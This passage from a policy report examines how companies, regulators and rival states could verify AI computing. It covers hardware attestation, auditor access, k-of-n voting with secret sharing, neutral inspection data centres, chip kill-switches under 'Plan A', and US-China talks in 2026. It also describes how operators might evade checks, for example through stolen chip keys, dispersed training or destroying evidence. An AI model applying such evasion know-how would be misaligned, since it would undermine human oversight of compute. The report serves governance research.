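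Schnabl and colleagues propose a public log of audited models. It has similar limits, and it couldn't reveal a model on a server that never reported to it.

### What NVIDIA requires of partner clouds

NVIDIA (2026) publishes requirements for the cloud companies it rents GPU capacity from, and offers these requirements as a reference for the rest of the industry. Two of them involve attestation. Providers must cryptographically sign all firmware and attest it during boot, and they must attest the host's firmware when they wipe storage drives between tenants. A related rule requires a TPM and Secure Boot on every platform.

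The requirements don't specify who should verify the boot evidence or whether the tenant may see it, and they don't mandate confidential mode. Providers must let tenants look up the hardware's serial numbers and firmware versions, but the provider supplies this list, so a dishonest one could edit it.

Enforcement is also light. NVIDIA tests what it can, and providers grade themselves on requirements that have no clear test before a review. The April edition (NVIDIA, 2026) still listed the test for the firmware rule as "TBD".

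This is a missed opportunity, because NVIDIA has more influence over these companies than most regulators do. It supplies their chips and is sometimes their customer, and it has shown with Fleet Intelligence that it will make foreign clouds install its software. If NVIDIA required them to offer tenants signed evidence from every supported GPU, attestation would probably spread faster than it would through another standard.

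### What outside auditors can see

Outside auditors already examine some of these companies, but they mostly look at how the companies are run. NVIDIA requires its partner clouds to have at least a SOC 2 Type 1 report, in which an accountant assesses the design of a company's security controls at one point in time. SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2025) confirms that Intel's management of Trust Authority met the ISO 27001 security standard, and is valid from October 2025 to September 2026. Neither kind of audit establishes that a particular server ran approved firmware or that a particular verdict was correct.

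*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a student research report by Ruiloba Portilla (2025), finds that current rules and voluntary commitments for AI developers rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Lawmakers and the White House have since turned to outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor under such an accord gets whatever access the company agrees to give, and none of those three commitments by itself entitles the auditor to evidence from a server.

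State bills, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, also deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, the California bill would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. A register could help keep out unqualified or compromised auditors, but enrolment alone doesn't let anyone query a machine.

To use hardware evidence, an auditor would need more specific rights than a general duty to cooperate provides. A developer that only has to hand over records can supply old tokens from its most compliant servers. The auditor needs to choose the nonces and when the evidence is produced, receive the raw evidence as well as the verifier's verdict, and have a list of every machine in scope. It also needs the reference values and a way to find out what they represent.

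Many developers rent their servers from cloud companies. A law that obliges the developer to cooperate doesn't automatically oblige the cloud company that controls the hosts, or the chip maker that holds the keys, reference values and revocation records. An auditor with full access to the developer's offices and staff could still depend on both companies to learn whether a server's evidence was genuine.

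## How could companies, regulators and rival states share the authority to verify?

Chip makers and cloud companies hold most of the five powers over evidence because they built attestation for their own customers. A regulator may be able to accept this, but when a state is checking a rival, both will want some of the powers for themselves. There are at least four ways to divide them. National regulators can inspect sites in their own countries and accept one another's results. Two rival states can inspect each other. Several states can give the job to an international body. Or they can build a technical system that acts only when enough of them approve.

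| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who can accuse | Who can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators that recognise each other's results | The home regulator, while foreign ones see its conclusions | The home regulator, or a foreign one that doubts it | The home regulator, while foreign ones can stop accepting its results | The home government |
| Two rival states | Each state's inspectors, within agreed limits | Either state | Either state, through sanctions or by leaving the agreement | The inspected state, by refusing access |
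| International body | The body's staff | The staff or member states | Member states | The inspected state, and any member with a veto |
| Jointly controlled technical system | Mostly software, while people see a pass or a fail | Anyone whom the rules allow to challenge a result | The system, for instance by withholding a licence that chips need to run | As many key holders as the voting rule requires |

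Every arrangement still needs the cooperation of the operator and the chip maker.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points to civil aviation, shipping and finance as models for mutual recognition. In a similar scheme for AI, an international organisation would judge whether each state had put common standards into its law, and the state's own agency would deal with the companies. States can also send experts to assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering. Inspected states tend to prefer such indirect checks because their own regulators can keep secrets from leaving the country. The states doing the checking tend to prefer direct inspection because it gives them more reliable information.

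If Britain and Japan recognised each other's safety audits, a company that serves the same model in both countries could need one audit instead of two. Mutual recognition would do little between the United States and China, because each country's regulator answers to the government that the other distrusts.

A regulator can also share authority with the companies it supervises. Harack and colleagues suggest that a regulator could build a facility for checking sensitive records and let industry and civil society groups inspect its hardware and code. The companies could then confirm that the regulator learns only whether they complied, without seeing their models or their customers' data.

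### When several verifiers must approve

Once there is more than one verifier, they need a rule for disagreements. Suppose a result counts only if at least k of n verifiers approve it. Then

verifiers who must collude to pass false evidence = k

verifiers who can block true evidence = n − k + 1

Blocking approval takes n − k + 1 parties, because their refusal leaves only k − 1 others, one short of the k required. Raising k therefore makes fraud harder but obstruction easier.

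As an example, suppose each verifier has a 10% chance of approving false evidence, because of a bribe or a mistake, and a 10% chance of refusing true evidence. If they decide independently, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Must collude to pass false evidence | Can block true evidence | Chance that false evidence passes | Chance that true evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
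| Two of two | 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If each verifier independently errs 10% of the time, a two-of-two rule passes false evidence 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), because both verifiers must approve it, but fails true evidence 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), because either can refuse it. Under two-of-three, either error requires at least two verifiers to be wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Adding a third verifier therefore makes fraud somewhat easier but makes an honest operator much less likely to fail.

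Both rules protect less than the table suggests if the inspected state has a vote, because it will always approve its own evidence. If China and the United States must both approve evidence from a data centre in China, the United States alone decides the result and can reject honest evidence indefinitely. If Switzerland joins and two of the three must approve, the United States can no longer block approval by itself, but China can get false evidence approved by persuading, bribing or threatening Switzerland. The states could restore the odds in the table by giving the inspected state's vote to another neutral country, but neither the United States nor China would readily accept a verdict in which it had no vote.

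A voting rule protects against dishonest verifiers, but only if the verifiers don't all share the same weaknesses. If three verifiers all use NVIDIA's service to judge the GPU, they amount to one verifier for that part of the evidence. A voting rule also doesn't help if all the verifiers receive the same false evidence. Three honest verifiers will all approve a report that the operator signed with a stolen chip key.

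Cryptography can enforce a voting rule, so that nobody has to trust an official to count the votes. In secret sharing, a dealer splits a key into n shares, any k of which are enough to recover it. For two-of-three, the dealer hides the key s in the equation of a straight line:

f(x) = s + ax

If s is 7 and the dealer picks 5 for a, the three verifiers receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Any two of them can draw the line and read its height at zero, which is 7. A single verifier has only one point, and a line through it can have any height at zero. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the key. More advanced versions need no dealer and let the verifiers sign jointly without assembling the key in one place.

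Harack and colleagues consider using such methods for licences that AI chips would need in order to run. If every key holder must sign, each has a veto, and destroying the only copy of any one key would block all future licences. They therefore think states must also consider rules that don't require everyone's consent.

The number of verifiers who must agree can depend on the decision. It seems sensible to let any one verifier open an inquiry, which takes up some of an honest operator's time, but to require two of three to agree before anybody switches off a data centre.

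### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues' main proposal for rival states combines verification hardware at the operator's sites with a separate data centre for checking the records. The second is a larger and more formal version of the mutually trusted cluster. The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator runs its workloads at its own site. Either the chips' confidential mode or special devices in the network produce hashes of the data, code and model weights, and both sides keep the hashes.
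2. The operator later sends the real data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre, which confirms that it matches the hashes.
3. The inspecting party sends its own secret tests. Each side has already examined the code that the other wants to run.
4. The data centre runs the tests, tells both sides whether the work complied, and deletes the data.

As in the audits that Schnabl and colleagues propose, the operator keeps its model secret and the inspecting party keeps its tests secret.

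If the states used both ways of producing hashes in parallel, an operator would have to defeat both, because they have different roots of trust. Harack and colleagues prefer network devices to new security features in the chips. The devices can be simple enough for both sides to inspect, or to manufacture together in an older type of chip factory, while a new on-chip feature might need the cooperation of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei.

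A third state or an international organisation would run the neutral data centre, and both rivals would verify and monitor it. In normal operation, the two-of-two rule would apply, so nothing would go in or out unless both rivals agreed. Either rival might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data there, in case somebody attacks the building. That right would protect secrets, but it would also let a state that expects to fail a check destroy the evidence at the site.

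Location matters because a host government can always seize a facility by force, even if foreign guards protect it, as they do at embassies. It can also limit which people and equipment get in. Harack and colleagues therefore favour a host country that isn't closely aligned with either side. They also suggest using several facilities in different countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to shut down the only one.

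If software gives an unclear answer, a person may have to look at the operator's data. An assessor inside the facility could study an agreed part of it and send out a single bit indicating whether the work complied. Harack and colleagues suggest that even a flag visible from outside the building could serve as a backup signal. Because nobody can erase an assessor's memory, they also discuss banning assessors from working for AI companies or governments for some years afterwards and, in the most sensitive cases, having them live in isolation for years. The researchers think isolation would be unworkable in most situations, which seems right.

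A state could also place some of the chips it uses for ordinary AI computing in neutral territory. If it left the agreement, it would risk losing them. Rivals could increase the share they keep there at the same pace, so that each would risk losing more by leaving.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that operators can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They also say network devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy. That looks optimistic, because the closest design, the gateway for a site's outgoing traffic, had run only as a slow software simulation. States could start building the neutral data centre immediately, but nobody has published robust solutions to some of the security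 problems it would face. Several of the schemes in the report would fail if it proved impossible to secure.

### Sending inspectors instead

MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argues that states could send international inspectors to data centres instead of waiting for new hardware. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and wants an agreement that could halt development. The inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START treaties on nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology.

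Remote checks by secure chips would need less continuous access, but MIRI accepts that a well-resourced attacker could extract the keys from current chips. Relying on inspectors requires a tighter and more detailed agreement, because states have to let foreigners into buildings that may also be used for military work. The inspected state can still refuse to let inspectors in, but a refusal is harder to blame on a technical fault than a missing signed report is.

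Simple rules are the easiest for inspectors to check. They can confirm that a hall full of chips has no power much more easily than they can tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model. MIRI also recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because the supply chain for chips is narrow and many data centres don't train AI at all. If inspectors watched only the largest sites, a cheating state would have a reason to spread its training over smaller ones.

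The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows how an international body can organise verification. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the agency uses to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency collects three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources, including public information and other states. It compares them and reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A state that falsifies its report therefore has to make the other information match it too.

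One of those reports lists all the nuclear material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. The agency checks whether the totals balance, much as compute accounting does with chip-hours. Krawec's equivalent for AI is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, servers and network equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. She is more hopeful about a public database of AI-related news, company announcements, patents and shipping records, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

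The comparison is limited because many of the agency's tools measure radioactivity or the nuclear material itself, and a forbidden training run leaves nothing comparable to measure. The agency's rights in each state also depend on which agreements that state has signed.

The IAEA also has limited power to act. If it finds that a state has broken its obligations, its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. An AI agency with the same route to enforcement could accuse the United States or China, but the accused state, as a permanent member, could veto any action by the Council.

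### Chips that either state could halt

Plan A tries to avoid that problem by building enforcement into the chips. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published the plan as a recommendation for how the United States should handle superintelligence. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners on safety to get ahead.

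Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out rules under which factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Sites that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either China or the United States stop the chips from working at any time.

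Running the chips would require two of two approvals, so either state could stop them by refusing. A state that accused the other of cheating could act at once, without waiting for a tribunal or a vote. Once caught, a cheating state could no longer use the covered chips to race ahead, but any chips it had hidden would keep running.

A state could use the halt as a weapon. By the time such a system existed, the chips might be running hospitals, banks and power grids, and either government could threaten to stop them during a dispute over something else. A criminal who stole one state's key could do the same. Harack and colleagues describe a similar worry in Pakistan when the United States considered sharing technology to help secure the country's nuclear weapons. The Pakistani government feared that the technology would let Washington prevent their use, and no method available at the time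 could settle the doubt.

One reply is that each side could threaten the other. Harack and colleagues, discussing licences that a rival controls, point out that nuclear deterrence also depends on mutual vulnerability. The comparison holds only partly, because a state that has more AI chips, or whose economy depends more on them, would lose more from a mutual halt. The states could limit the damage by exempting chips that run essential services, but they would then need to verify that nobody was training a model on the exempt chips.

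Adding a third key holder wouldn't fix this without a trade-off. If two of three states had to agree before a halt, Washington couldn't act alone to stop either Chinese hospitals or a forbidden Chinese training run. Plan A attracts rivals because it allows a quick response, but that speed depends on the same power to act alone that makes the plan easy to abuse.

Other critics called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" of surveillance. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in a similar way. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a police state. There are fewer AI chip factories than drug factories, and larger companies own them. The essay's guess is that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about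 30% a year.

The rules wouldn't cover phones and laptops at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and a state could hardly organise that in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double from its current level, the plan's options would include capping them or redesigning them so that they couldn't train AI.

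This is a good answer to the claim that registering chip factories must lead to a police state. It is less convincing about data centres, which hold far more information about people than pharmacies do. A foreign government could also shut down a data centre remotely, which it could not do to an American pharmacy. After 2030, Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this is a real loss of freedom, but doubts that companies would still give away models that cost billions of dollars to train.

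A further objection is that the arrangement could give some parties too much power. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that governments should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. The same concern applies to governments. Under Plan A, a hospital in Kuala Lumpur could lose its AI service because of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, and Malaysia would have no vote. Supporters can reply that an uncontrolled race also leaves Malaysia without a vote, and that the power to halt chips is narrower than control over what they compute. Both points are fair, but states that don't believe the alternative is a dangerous race have little reason to hand over a key.

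### How more assurance can expose more secrets

The history of arms control suggests that states often refuse technically possible checks because of what else the checks would reveal. In the 1963 dispute over nuclear tests, the two sides disagreed over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, but either number would have left most ambiguous events unexamined. If instruments had recorded, say, 50 tremors that could have been explosions, three random inspections would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%. Inspectors would have had a better chance of catching a test because they would have picked the most suspicious tremors. Still, four more inspections wouldn't have brought them close to certainty, and each would have brought foreign inspectors onto sensitive territory.

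A War on the Rocks article draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so states can count them without learning much about anything other than missiles. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who examines one may learn a company's trade secrets. Partly for this reason, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system. An AI data centre has something in common with both, because it is a large building that uses a lot of power, but its chips may serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

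War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat governed by both states would compare a narrow set of those records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two states would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

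The article mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Inspectors who want more assurance need more data, and the data may show how quickly a state can gather its chips for a large run or which buildings do military work. If the states restrict the data to protect those secrets, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more checks. Better AI makes the problem harder, because software that finds a hidden training run can also draw other conclusions from records that looked harmless when a state handed them over. A state therefore has to consider what its rival might learn from old data with future tools.

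Harack and colleagues describe a way for rivals to verify military computing, though they call the idea speculative. Both sides would inspect AI servers in a sealed shipping container at a joint facility. The owner would then move the container to a secret place, from which sensors would keep reporting whether anyone had opened it. But the other side could locate the container by setting off small earthquakes or electromagnetic pulses in several places and noting when the sensors picked them up. Less precise sensors would make this harder, but they might also miss some tampering.

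War on the Rocks argues that agreements should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and let the inspected state check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. The neutral data centre attempts this separation by releasing only a pass or a fail. The timing of those results can still reveal something. If the operator submits records whenever a training run ends, the dates show how often it trains. A fixed schedule, with dummy records when there is nothing to report, would hide that. War on the Rocks considers it unproven that any such separation would hold against a state, and also warns that no verification system can make states want restraint. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to join.

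### One site and three governments

All four arrangements become more complicated when a data centre is subject to more than one government. States usually claim authority over what happens on their territory, but they can also claim it over their own companies abroad. For example, a Chinese company might operate a data centre in Kenya that uses NVIDIA GPUs.

| Government | What it has authority over | What it can provide or withhold |
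|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The building and the land | Entry for inspectors, electricity |
| China | The operator | Job records, access to servers, staff who can answer questions |
| United States | The chip maker | Device certificates, reference values, revocation records |

An inspecting party might need something from all three, in which case any one of them could block the check. They can also give conflicting orders. For example, Kenyan law might require the operator to hand over its records while Chinese law forbids it, so the operator would have to break one of the two laws.

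Such overlaps are common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. Measured by investment, which they use as a rough stand-in for computing capacity, the operators divide as follows:

| Operator | Share of investment |
|---|---|
| US company | 48% |
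| Chinese company | 5% |
| Company from the host country (outside the US and China) | 11% |
| No operator identified | 36% |

US companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these included many of the largest. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. In every AI project for which the researchers found GPU information, at least some of the GPUs were US designs. A government that builds a data centre at home to gain independence may therefore still rely on an operator and a chip maker under US jurisdiction.

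Richardson and colleagues combine their figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

This very rough figure is the share of world capacity on which the US government may have some legal claim. If US companies also ran all the projects with no known operator, the share would be about 93%. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the survey probably undercounts sites beyond US reach. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction boom.

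Richardson and colleagues note that a legal claim does not guarantee control, since the result depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. They expect Washington to have to negotiate with host countries. An agreement on AI inspections would have to settle at least whose order the operator obeys when two conflict. The chip maker's government would also have to promise not to have certificates revoked over an unrelated dispute.

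The imbalance affects which arrangement each side would accept. The United States can already demand records from many foreign sites through its own companies, and it would give up some of that advantage by joining a body in which every state has an equal vote. China has much less reach through its operators abroad, at least on these figures, so it has more to gain from shared control, but it would have to open its own data centres in return.

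### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and warn each other of incidents, but this falls well short of letting either country verify anything. They announced the plan after President Trump hosted President Xi in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", but both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a next round by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or money for verification.

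According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Each side would rely on the other's domestic reporting system, as regulators do under mutual recognition, but with no way to check it.

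The United States was still working on its half of that in the summer. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they do, each side will learn how the other says it tests models, but won't see evidence that a particular model passed.

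Some specialists think the talks should go no further. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange of technical practices and oppose anything like an arms control negotiation. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. These are political judgements, and a serious incident could change them quickly.

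In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, employees of AI companies called on governments to pace the development of frontier AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They still want faster work on verification technology, because without that technology, governments that later decided to slow down together would have no way to check each other's compliance.

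The full report behind that article, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Those institutes could begin with a small mutually trusted cluster shared by friendly governments, to test the hardware and the voting rules before a rival state had to rely on them.
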